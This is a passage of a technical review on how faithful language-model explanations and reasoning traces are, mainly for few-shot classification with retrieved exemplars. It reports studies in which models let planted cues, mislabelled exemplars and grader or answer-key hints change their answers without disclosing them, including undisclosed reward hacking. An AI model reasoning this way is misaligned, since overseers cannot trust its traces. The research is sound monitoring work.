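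All four models wrote more consistent but less factual explanations when they answered before explaining. Perhaps a model that has already given an answer tends to write whatever would justify it, including details that are not in the story.

Consistency also depends heavily on wording. Ye and Durrett swapped the two halves of each rationale so that it began with the person who is the answer. This raised the consistency of InstructGPT's explain-first explanations from 64.8% to 97.6%, but lowered its average accuracy from 58.5% to 50.6%. The swapped explanation in effect starts with the answer, so the rest only has to agree with it.

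For e-SNLI, Ye and Durrett judged only consistency, because many explanations rely on common knowledge that they could not check against the two sentences. They judged only the explanations that InstructGPT gave with the label-first prompt. These were consistent 98.8% of the time, but only 62.0% of the labels were correct. At least 92 of the 95 wrong labels therefore came with an explanation that supported them.

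Some of those explanations may have been false too. In one printed example, the first sentence describes two construction workers talking in a truck, and the second states two people are outside a truck. GPT-3 labelled the second sentence true "because two people are outside a truck".

An explanation that is false but consistent with the label can easily mislead someone who reads it instead of the original text. Suppose a bank's model labels a customer's message "card not arrived" and outputs the explanation that the delivery date has passed. The explanation fits the label, so a clerk would have to read the message to discover that it mentions no date. If the explanation didn't fit the label, the clerk would have a reason to check the message.

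### False explanations as a warning sign

False explanations often accompany wrong answers, so they are useful for finding errors. Ye and Durrett report how often an answer's correctness matched its explanation's factuality, and one can use their figures to calculate InstructGPT's accuracy separately for answers with true and false explanations.

| Task | Order | Accuracy when the explanation was true | Accuracy when it was false |
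|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial stories | Explanation first | 67% | 35% |
| Artificial stories | Answer first | 93% | 14% |
| HotpotQA | Explanation first | 76% | 6% |
| HotpotQA | Answer first | 73% | 12% |

The signal is weakest for the artificial stories when the explanation comes first, because many of those explanations were inconsistent with the answers. Only one person fits each question, so an explanation that is true and consistent with the answer always leads to the right one. When InstructGPT gave a true explanation but a wrong answer, the facts it cited did not support that answer.

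When the model answered before explaining, consistency alone was a poor indicator of whether the answer was right. InstructGPT was right in 56% of the stories where its explanation was consistent, barely more than its 55% overall.

On the artificial stories, Ye and Durrett used a program to choose answers based on this signal. It went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers, each with its explanation, and chose the first whose explanation was true. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

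Ordinary text has no such exact check, so for e-SNLI they used word overlap as a rough substitute. The score v is the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the first sentence. A small model then adjusts the label probabilities:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p is the list of probabilities that InstructGPT gave the three labels, and [p; v] is that list with the overlap score v appended. The weights W and b are learned from a few labelled items, and softmax turns the results into new probabilities. The label with the highest new probability becomes the final answer, which may differ from InstructGPT's original one.

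With 128 labelled items, adjusting the probabilities using the overlap score raised the accuracy of label-first prompting from 59.4% to 68.5%. Adjusting them without the score gave 65.4%, so most of the gain did not come from the explanations. The score added the other 3.1 points, but it added nothing with only 32 labelled items.

Ye and Durrett also used the 128 items as a retrieval pool, choosing the nearest 32 as exemplars without explanations. This reached 58.9%, compared with 56.8% for random exemplars. Labelled data this scarce may be more useful for correcting the model's probabilities than for retrieval.

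Word overlap is a crude measure of truth. The sound explanation "not every person is a girl" shares two of its six words with the sentence about bowling, so v = 0.33, while the false explanation about the truck shares three of six and scores higher, at v = 0.50. The adjustment can still work because W lets the same overlap count differently for each label, but the gain may come partly from learning what explanations for each label usually look like.

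On HotpotQA, Ye and Durrett used a similar score to decide which questions the model should leave unanswered. They measured accuracy at every cut-off, from answering only the questions where confidence was highest to answering all of them, and averaged the results. The average was 59.6 without explanations, 64.4 with explanations first, and 68.8 after they trained the adjustment on 64 labelled questions.

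### Later tests of order and consistency

Explaining first seems to lower accuracy less in newer models. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on five datasets, including personal attacks on Wikipedia and scientific claims. The exemplars were again random, and each explanation consisted of passages quoted from the text. On average, explaining first instead of last lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for GPT-4 and 0.9 for Gemini. Quoting passages is much simpler than writing a chain of reasoning, which may also help explain the smaller loss.

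Consistency between explanation and label is now easy to achieve. *READER* (2026) presents a detector of AI-written text whose rationale supported its verdict in every example checked. A simple classifier could recover the verdict from the rationale 99.8% of the time, even with the words "AI" and "human" removed.

A consistent explanation is weak evidence for a label, however, because a model can write one for almost any label. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four open models to explain each of the three possible labels for 500 natural-language inference items, and let them decline if a label was indefensible. Three of the models explained all three labels for every item, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87 labels per item. Human experts had explained an average of 1.76.

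The models also rated their own explanations leniently. Average validity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.71 to 0.85 when the models were shown one explanation at a time. The averages fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when they were shown all their explanations for an item together, including those for rival labels. A checking program should therefore compare explanations for several labels instead of judging one alone.

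*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions on which even a reasoning-trained model, under adversarial pressure, reasoned to the right answer and then gave a different one. When GPT-4o reread 100 of these reasoning traces, it identified the same conclusion as the original judge in 86 and a different conclusion in one, and could not identify a conclusion in the other 13.

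### Are newer explanations true?

*I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent check of explanations in a text classification task. Without exemplars, models had to decide whether a person or a language model had written a text, and explain why. Three of the researchers then judged each explanation. The accuracies below are calculated from their counts for 200 texts per model.

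| Model | Label accuracy when the explanation was true | Label accuracy when it was false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% (92 of 102) | 51% (50 of 98) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% (72 of 89) | 40% (44 of 111) |
| Qwen2 72B | 86% (86 of 100) | 43% (43 of 100) |

A false explanation is still a sign that the label may be wrong, but 33 to 38% of the correct labels also had false explanations. The link may be partly an artefact, because judges who know that a label is wrong may be more likely to reject its explanation.

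The errors differ from those in the artificial stories. Among correct labels with false explanations, only 2 to 6% of the errors were invented features and 2 to 5% were faulty logic. Most involved features that do not separate the two classes, such as grammatical mistakes, which the models sometimes took as a sign of machine writing. Checking such an explanation against the text would not reveal the problem because the mistakes may be there, so the judge has to know whether they are evidence for the label.

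Elbakian and Carton compared the passages the models quoted with those human annotators marked. On the Wikipedia comments, GPT-4's passages matched with an F1 of 0.85 when its label was correct and 0.15 when it was wrong. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the annotators marked passages only in comments that contained an attack. When the model wrongly flagged a harmless comment, anything it quoted counted as an error. On a set of health questions, the scores were closer, at 0.37 for correct labels and 0.29 for wrong ones.

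Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used a simple word-based classifier to find the words in each text that counted for or against a label. On AG News, DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned 15% of the strongest opposing words when its label was correct and 25% when it was wrong. But these words opposed the word-based classifier's label, not necessarily DeepSeek-R1's. If the word-based classifier was right and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, some of them would have supported DeepSeek-R1's label. The higher percentage could therefore just mean that DeepSeek-R1's explanations were consistent with its wrong labels.

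The style of an explanation may also reveal errors. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports that programs could use the wording of a model's rationales to detect when it had mislabelled classroom talk, with an F1 of about 0.83. Detection may get harder because wrong rationales look more like correct ones as models write more fluently.

There is little evidence on more recent models. In *From Triage to Impact*, Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to quote the words that showed whom a hateful Persian post targeted and which moral ideas it invoked. Word overlap with the reference passages ranged from 45 to 72% for targets and from 29 to 56% for moral ideas. Gemini 3.5 Flash had produced most of the references, so a low score may mean only that two models quoted different words.

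### True and consistent, but still not faithful

An explanation can pass both of Ye and Durrett's tests and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the label. People can give unfaithful explanations too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched.

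*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from e-SNLI. The first sentence describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the second states that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" ("neither") a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model switched to "entailment" ("true"), with a probability of 93.8%. It explained that the man was sweeping the ground, which implied he was outdoors. This explanation is true of the man and supports the new label, but he was sweeping in the original sentence too, and the explanation did not mention "greyish", the only change.

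## Influences on the label that the reasoning does not mention

In the e-SNLI example, adding one word changed the label, but the explanation did not mention that word. Exemplars can also influence a label without being mentioned, and this is harder to notice because someone checking a trace will usually compare it only with the new text. Researchers have mostly studied such influences with multiple-choice questions. They add a cue to the prompt pointing to a particular answer, measure how often the model switches to that answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

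### A pattern in the position of the answers

Miles Turpin and co-authors made this kind of test well known in 2023. In few-shot prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they reordered the options in the exemplars so that the correct one was always (A). An answer's position has no bearing on whether it is right, so any shift towards (A) on new questions had to come from the pattern. According to a follow-up that Turpin co-wrote, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), the models did shift, and they wrote reasoning that justified (A) without mentioning the pattern.

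The test yields two numbers:

influence = P(cued answer | prompt with cue) − P(cued answer | prompt without cue)

disclosure = traces that report the cue's effect / answers that the cue changed

Answer position now seems to have almost no influence on the label, so it matters little whether the reasoning mentions it. Chua and colleagues dropped the always-(A) pattern from their tests because it hardly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, moved a wrong answer to position (A) for 12 newer models, without exemplars to establish a pattern. Only 186 of 5,976 answers (3.1%) switched to it.

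### Exemplars that did change the answer

Other cues in the exemplars strongly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chua and colleagues tested three, each of which always pointed to a wrong answer. The exemplars had labels but no rationales, and the model reasoned step by step. The researchers then read a sample of the reasoning traces in which the model had given the cued answer.

| Cue | Cued answer given without the cue (%) | With the cue (%) | Traces that mentioned it |
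|---|---|---|---|
| A black square marks the correct option in each exemplar, and a wrong option in the new question | 12.5 | 64.2 | 0 of 55 |
| One exemplar is the new question itself, with a wrong label | 12.5 | 48.0 | 0 of 46 |
| In exemplars about bets, the "right decision" is always the one that turned out well | 13.2 | 47.6 | 0 of 15 |

The second cue is the most relevant to retrieval because it occurs when the nearest neighbour is a mislabelled duplicate. Accuracy fell from 61.7% to 35.3% even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore incorrect labels. The model did not mention the cue in any of 46 traces. It may still mention it sometimes, but a true rate above about 6% would be unlikely to produce that result.

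One of these questions asked which of four facts was established before 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The correct answer is that fossils of extinct species exist, and GPT-3.5 chose it when the prompt contained no cue. When an exemplar gave the same question with the answer "Mendelian principles", the model chose that instead and did not mention the exemplar in its trace. It wrote that people had known of fossils since ancient times and that Mendel worked in the mid-19th century, then concluded that Mendelian principles "were established slightly earlier than the discovery of fossilized remains".

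Many traces contained no such contradiction for a careful reader to catch. Chua and colleagues rated GPT-3.5's reasoning on MMLU exam questions. In 27.2% of all traces, the model gave the cued wrong answer and supported it coherently. In another 24.1%, it gave the cued answer with visibly flawed reasoning. A reader could therefore have caught only about half of the affected answers by reading the traces.

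### From planted patterns to ordinary neighbours

Retrieved examples often share a label, and models tend to favour labels that appear often or near the end of the prompt. A model classifying a bank's customer messages might therefore choose "card not arrived" mainly because the retrieved examples have that label, while only the customer's two-week wait appears in its reasoning.

Unlike the position of an answer, the neighbours' labels are usually good evidence. On BANKING77, copying the nearest neighbour's label was right most of the time. A model that follows these labels is doing what the designer of the prompt intended. The only problem is that the trace may give a wrong impression of where the evidence came from.

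The neighbours' labels can determine the predicted label even when everything in the trace is true. Suppose that, based on the message alone, the odds of "card not arrived" against "delivery time" are 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. If the neighbours' labels triple those odds to 6 to 3, the probability rises to 67% and the predicted label changes to "card not arrived". A trace that cites only the two-week wait would describe the message accurately but omit the neighbours' labels, which caused the change.

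A clerk who uses the trace as a check might count the neighbours and the reasoning as two independent reasons to trust the label when they agree. If the neighbours shaped the reasoning, the two amount to only one reason, and the clerk would have no warning when the neighbours' labels were wrong.

Exemplars do not always make clear whether a pattern is spurious or is evidence of what a label means. In one of the questions about bets, Michael has a 97% chance of winning $50 and a 3% chance of losing $5, takes the bet and loses. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that the bet was worth $48.35 on average, then answered that Michael had made the wrong decision. Chua and colleagues count this as an error because a good decision should not depend on luck. But the label had matched the outcome in every exemplar, so it was reasonable to infer that "right decision" meant "good result" here. When a bank invents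 its own categories, the exemplars are supposed to teach the model such task-specific meanings.

Training a model to resist such cues could therefore do harm as well as good, since retrieval would add little if the classifier had learned to disregard its exemplars. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to reason the same way whether or not a user had suggested an answer. The fine-tuned model gave the mislabelled exemplar's answer 22.8% of the time instead of 48.0%, but still none of 30 traces mentioned the exemplar. It also got worse at tasks that required following unusual instructions, such as repeating a text with its mistakes, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

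These experiments show that exemplars can change an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. It is plausible to infer that ordinary neighbours do the same in text classification, but the experiments did not test this. They used artificial cues that always pointed to a wrong answer, and exam-style questions instead of texts to classify.

### Do reasoning-trained models disclose more?

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the mislabelled-exemplar and black-square tests on three reasoning-trained models and seven ordinary ones, using MMLU questions. GPT-4o judged whether each trace made clear that the cue was why the model chose its answer over another. Merely mentioning the cue did not count.

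| Model | Switched to the mislabelled exemplar's answer (%) | Disclosed it (%) | Switched to the marked answer (%) | Disclosed it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.5 | 25.4 | 12.9 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21.8 | 48.8 | 21.6 | 35.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 15.4 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Seven ordinary models | 7.4 to 25.2 | 0 to 1.7 | 13.9 to 43.5 | 0.6 to 3.9 |

The reasoning-trained models mentioned these cues far more often than the others did, but still omitted them in most cases. Some of the switches would have happened without the cues, since adding the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" changed 1 to 4% of answers. For the three reasoning-trained models, such changes could account for at most about a quarter of the switches to the mislabelled answer, so they explain only a small part of the models' failure to mention the cues.

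The disclosures were not always correct either, so a statement that an exemplar decided the label also needs checking. When DeepSeek-R1's trace attributed its answer to the mislabelled exemplar, the answer had switched only 37% of the time, compared with 49% for QwQ and 84% for Gemini.

Chua and Evans suggest that the way developers train ordinary models may discourage them from disclosing cues. They gave GPT-4o pairs of responses with the same answer, only one of which disclosed the cue, and had it score how well each followed the user's instructions. It usually gave the higher score to the response that did not disclose the cue. A model trained on such scores could learn to leave cues out. This evidence is indirect, because Chua and Evans had no access to the scoring models that developers use.

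Yanda Chen and co-authors (2025) tested two reasoning-trained models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint on MMLU and GPQA questions. The hints included an expert's supposed opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and code that revealed the answer the grading program would accept. A Claude model judged the reasoning traces. Young reports disclosure rates of 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and notes that the traces without disclosure tended to be longer. A long, detailed trace can therefore omit what influenced the answer. Chen and co-authors also found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

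Young's own study used the same six categories of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning-trained models of 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind. Excluding the position hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young scored the reasoning in these cases in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a program first accepted any reasoning with matching keywords, such as "professor believes", and three other models voted on the rest.

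| Hint | Answers changed | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement (%) | Disclosed, by keywords and vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Answer in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Answer the grading program expects | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Answer from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
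| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

As judged by Claude, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. The overall rate is higher than in the earlier studies partly because 59% of the cases involve the last two hints, which invite the model to cheat and are easy to recognise as improper. Using a labelled neighbour breaks no rule, so these rates may overstate how often a model would mention one.

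Someone who sees only the final response will miss most disclosures. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a single answer, so a short response may have contained no explanation at all.

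Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on MMLU questions. The main experiment used two kinds of hint: a tag marking a wrong answer as verified, and a statement that a usually correct user believed the wrong answer. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, a keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in 20.7% of responses. The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, which had very few trials.

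The 20.7% includes responses in which the hint had no effect, so it is not comparable with the other studies' rates. In one of Mehta's examples, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still answered "Gross Domestic Product" and did not mention the tag.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes in 99.4% of responses. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and deliberately left them out of their reasoning. But the question mentioned hints, suggested answers and metadata, and the original prompt was still in the conversation, so a model could have first noticed the hint when asked. Mehta acknowledges that the question may have inflated the rate.

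### How much an omission proves

A trace that leaves something out is not necessarily false. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that people also leave out many of the factors behind their decisions, and that nobody treats their explanations as worthless because of it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a trace can be useful without being complete. Developers may need only enough information to notice a problem.

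Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether omissions reflect compression, since a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. If so, a model that writes many traces for the same question should mention the hint in some of them. They sampled 128 traces per question from three small models and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If n traces remain and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it is

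1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a professor's opinion, this chance came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 traces, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%.

Sampling 16 traces can reveal a hint that any single trace would probably omit. If each trace had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81), but someone who reads a single trace would miss it nine times in ten. The objection is weakest for hints in the exemplars. When black squares marked the correct options there, almost no trace mentioned the squares, and sampling more traces barely helped.

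Some of the traces contained errors as well as omitting the cue. In the Darwin example, the model reversed the order of two discoveries to reach the cued answer. Such errors are likely when a cue points to a wrong answer, because sound reasoning would lead to a different one. When neighbours point to the right label, the trace can be true throughout, so not mentioning them does less harm.

Disclosure rates also depend heavily on how they are scored. Young's keywords and vote put Qwen3.5-27B's rate at 98.9%, the highest of the 12 models, while Claude's judgement put it at 68.3%, the seventh highest. The two methods differed most on the professor's opinion, probably because the keyword program accepted any mention of the professor, even if the trace then justified the answer in other ways. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the study by Chen and co-authors and 74.8% in Young's, where the hints were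 more explicit and the judge applied a broader definition. Even careful judges make mistakes, and the one Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time.

Instructions can also change acknowledgement rates. Chua and Evans found that asking ordinary models to include all relevant factors made no significant difference. In Mehta's main experiment, telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised acknowledgement by 1.1 points, which was not significant, while telling them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100%. In a separate test, however, the instruction to look for and report hints lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and increased how often models chose the hinted answer from 29.5% to 53.2%.

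When given the same instruction but no hint in the question, models appeared to report a hint in 68.2% of responses. Part of that rate may come from the scoring, because the keywords included "hint" and "notice", so a response such as "I notice no hints" would have counted as reporting one. The same flaw could have inflated the 100%.

Planted hints may not represent normal use. Researchers choose cues that are strong, wrong and easy to describe, and then examine only the answers that changed. Ordinary neighbours are usually right, and their influence is mixed with that of the text being classified. Models are not necessarily more likely to disclose this kind of influence. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern holds for classification,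 models would rarely mention the neighbours that helped them.

Models can also produce misleading reasoning without a planted cue. They sometimes generate arguments for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked separately whether Y is bigger than X.

### Swapping the retrieved exemplars

A direct test for retrieval would keep the new text fixed and change only its neighbours:

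1. Classify the text several times with its retrieved exemplars, and save each label and trace.
2. Repeat this with a harmless change, such as a neutral opening phrase, to measure how often the label changes by chance.
3. Keep the exemplars' texts but replace their shared label with another plausible one.
4. Restore the original labels, and replace the exemplars with equally similar texts that correctly carry the other label.
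5. Classify the text with no exemplars.

The number and order of exemplars should stay the same in the first four steps. Any rationales need rewriting in step 3, because the old ones would still support the old label. Step 3 shows how far the model follows labels even when they are wrong. Step 4 uses only correct exemplars, so it is closer to ordinary retrieval, where a different pool might have supplied different neighbours.

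For every label that changes, a judge would record whether the trace mentions the exemplars as an influence on the choice, and whether its description of the text has changed. For example, the customer who ordered a card two weeks ago asks how long it can take. With one set of neighbours, the trace might emphasise the two weeks and conclude that the card is late, while with the other set it might emphasise the question and conclude that the customer wants to know the usual delivery time. Each trace would look reasonable alone, and only comparing them would show that the neighbours had changed the label. The judge should also record traces that mention the exemplars as an influence when swapping them changes nothing, since DeepSeek-R1 often made this kind of mistake.

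Some labels change by chance, so even a model that disclosed every real influence and nothing else would have a disclosure rate below 100%. If swapping changes 15% of labels and a neutral phrase changes 3%, roughly 12 of every 15 changes are due to the swap, and the highest rate to expect is about 80%. With 1,000 texts, about 150 labels would change, enough to measure a disclosure rate of 25% with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

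Earlier studies have carried out parts of this test. Milios and colleagues changed the labels of retrieved exemplars, but their models answered without giving any reasoning. Chua and Evans did examine the reasoning, but they inserted a mislabelled exemplar instead of retrieving one. The two approaches would be easy to combine, and the results should be reported by how much the neighbours' original labels agree. Unanimous neighbours probably influence the label most, but the text being classified will usually support the same label, so swapping labels may be most informative where the original labels disagree.

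## Does changing the reasoning change the label, and can better examples make it faithful?

Swapping the retrieved exemplars can show whether they influence the label, and editing the reasoning trace can show whether the trace does. If the label stays the same whatever the trace contains, it probably did not depend on the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried four kinds of edit on a 175-billion-parameter chat model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

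### Four edits to a trace

An e-SNLI item printed in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* can serve as an example. The first sentence describes a woman asleep at home, and the second a woman in a red scarf making a shushing sign to a camera. The correct label is "contradiction". Suppose a model writes this trace:

1. The first sentence describes a woman who is asleep.
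2. The second describes a woman making a sign to a camera.
3. Nobody can do that while asleep.
4. The label is therefore "contradiction".

| Edit | How it works on this item | Result that would count against the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Ask for the label after zero, one, two or three sentences | The model already answers "contradiction" with no trace |
| Insert a mistake | Change sentence 1 to "The first sentence describes a woman posing for a photograph" and let the model continue | The model still answers "contradiction" |
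| Paraphrase it | Have a language model reword the opening sentences, then let the original model continue | Accuracy falls over many items, so the exact wording may carry information that readers cannot see |
| Replace it with filler | Put a row of dots where the trace was | Accuracy rises as much as with real reasoning, so the benefit may come from computation that the trace does not describe |

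Lanham and colleagues used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, without exemplars. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly all of them. Replacing it with dots brought no gain over answering without reasoning, and slightly lowered accuracy on some sets. The benefit of reasoning on these tasks therefore doesn't seem to come from information hidden in the wording or from extra computation.

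The results of the other two edits varied widely between tasks. To summarise them, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the trace it had seen, and measured the area over the curve. The area is 0 if the answer never changes, and a larger area means the model relied more on the trace.

The same measure works for one item if probabilities replace the counts. Suppose the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.70 with no trace, and 0.72, 0.80, 0.96 and 1.00 after each sentence. Joining these points with straight lines gives

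area over the curve = 1 − 0.25 × (0.70/2 + 0.72 + 0.80 + 0.96 + 1.00/2) ≈ 0.17

If the probabilities were 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.90 and 1.00, the area would be about 0.41. The table shows the areas that Lanham and colleagues found.

| Task | Area when cut short | Area with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
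| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% on the three science datasets. A model can also rely on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, the model relied heavily on its reasoning but gained only one point of accuracy.

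None of these tasks is ordinary text classification, but classifying news by topic may be similar to answering the science questions, since reasoning rarely changed GPT-4o's labels in Khrapunova's experiment on AG News.

### Are larger models less faithful?

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from one family. They used only the simplest test, which checks whether a model's answer changes when it reasons. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They suggested choosing a smaller model where faithful reasoning matters.

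That result came from one family of models in 2023, and later tests disagree about how general it is. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found the same trend in Llama 2. But they noticed that weak models often pick the same letter whatever the options say, which also makes their answers agree with and without reasoning. To correct for this, they divided the rate of agreement by how often a model repeated its letter when they shuffled the options.

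The corrected unfaithfulness score tracked accuracy so closely (R² = 0.74) that the researchers doubted it was a good measure of faithfulness. Part of this correlation comes from the formula, which divides a model's raw score by how often it picks the same letter after the answer options are reordered. A model that always picks (A) repeats its letter every time, so its score is divided by 1. A model that knows the answers to four-option questions repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time, because the correct answer moves, so its score is multiplied by about four.

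Siegel and colleagues found the opposite trend. Across 75 models from 13 families, larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful, as measured by whether their explanations mentioned the input changes that had altered the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help a second model predict the first's behavior on similar inputs. Among six Qwen3 models, explanations from larger models helped more, but proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

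These findings can all be true, because a large model's label may depend on its trace less often even if the trace describes more accurately what influenced that label. The 2023 result is therefore a poor reason to choose a small classifier today.

### What a changed or unchanged label means

A model may change its label after an edit to its reasoning simply because it copies the last line. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models ready-made solutions to arithmetic problems and put errors in the last third of each. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the sentence stating the answer, the same kind of edit lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

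Garcia also gave models correct steps followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Larger models may be less prone to this, but the test is still easy to misread if the reasoning states the label, because the model may just copy it. Sentence 4 of the e-SNLI example names the label, so the tester should delete it before editing anything else. The same applies to traces modelled on CARP's rationales, which tend to end by stating the label.

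An unchanged label is ambiguous too, because the item may be so easy that the model would have labeled it correctly with any trace or none. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same with and without reasoning when the model already strongly favored one answer, and that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when this preference was weak. The trace for an easy item can accurately describe why the label is right even if the model would have given the same label without it.

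The model may also notice an inserted mistake and correct it. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in correct solutions to arithmetic problems and examined how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continued. Sometimes the model pointed out the error and fixed it, and sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, much as models in the pattern tasks gave right answers after stating wrong rules. Only the silent corrections are evidence against the trace's faithfulness, because the written steps no longer lead to the answer.

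All three models recovered more often when the researchers added 101 to a number than when they added 1. With the larger change, GPT-4 corrected more errors openly, while the other two mostly made more silent corrections. GPT-4 also recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text. In classification, the text being classified is still in the prompt, so a model with "posing for a photograph" in its trace can use the original description of the woman as asleep to correct the error. Testers should therefore read the continuation as well as record the label.

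Even a label that depends entirely on the trace may be influenced by something missing from the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the trace and one around it. Editing the trace can reveal influence that bypasses it, but retrieved examples can also affect the label through the trace, by changing which facts the model writes about.

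In the bank example, the neighbours might lead the model to stress the customer's two-week wait. Removing the wait from the trace would then change the label, so the trace would pass the test even though it doesn't mention the neighbours.

### Choosing exemplars with faithful reasoning

Using more faithful traces as exemplars might teach a frozen model to write more faithful ones. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B on AQuA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA. It measured faithfulness by cutting each trace short and computing the area over the curve from the model's probabilities, as in the e-SNLI example.

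First, the model wrote traces for the training questions. The researchers then chose exemplars by one of four rules:

- **Deterministic uniform:** one trace per question, written without randomness, and a random choice of questions.
- **Deterministic faithful:** the same traces, but the questions whose traces scored highest for faithfulness.
- **Stochastic uniform:** ten varied traces per question, keeping the most faithful one, and a random choice of questions.
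- **Stochastic faithful:** the same best-of-ten traces, but the questions whose traces scored highest.

They also tried each rule with only questions the model had answered correctly. They chose the exemplars from the training set as a whole, without considering similarity to the new question. These are the averages over the three models and three datasets, without the correctness filter.

| Exemplars | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
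|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Random questions with correct answers, no reasoning | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Deterministic uniform | 0.59 | 0.38 |
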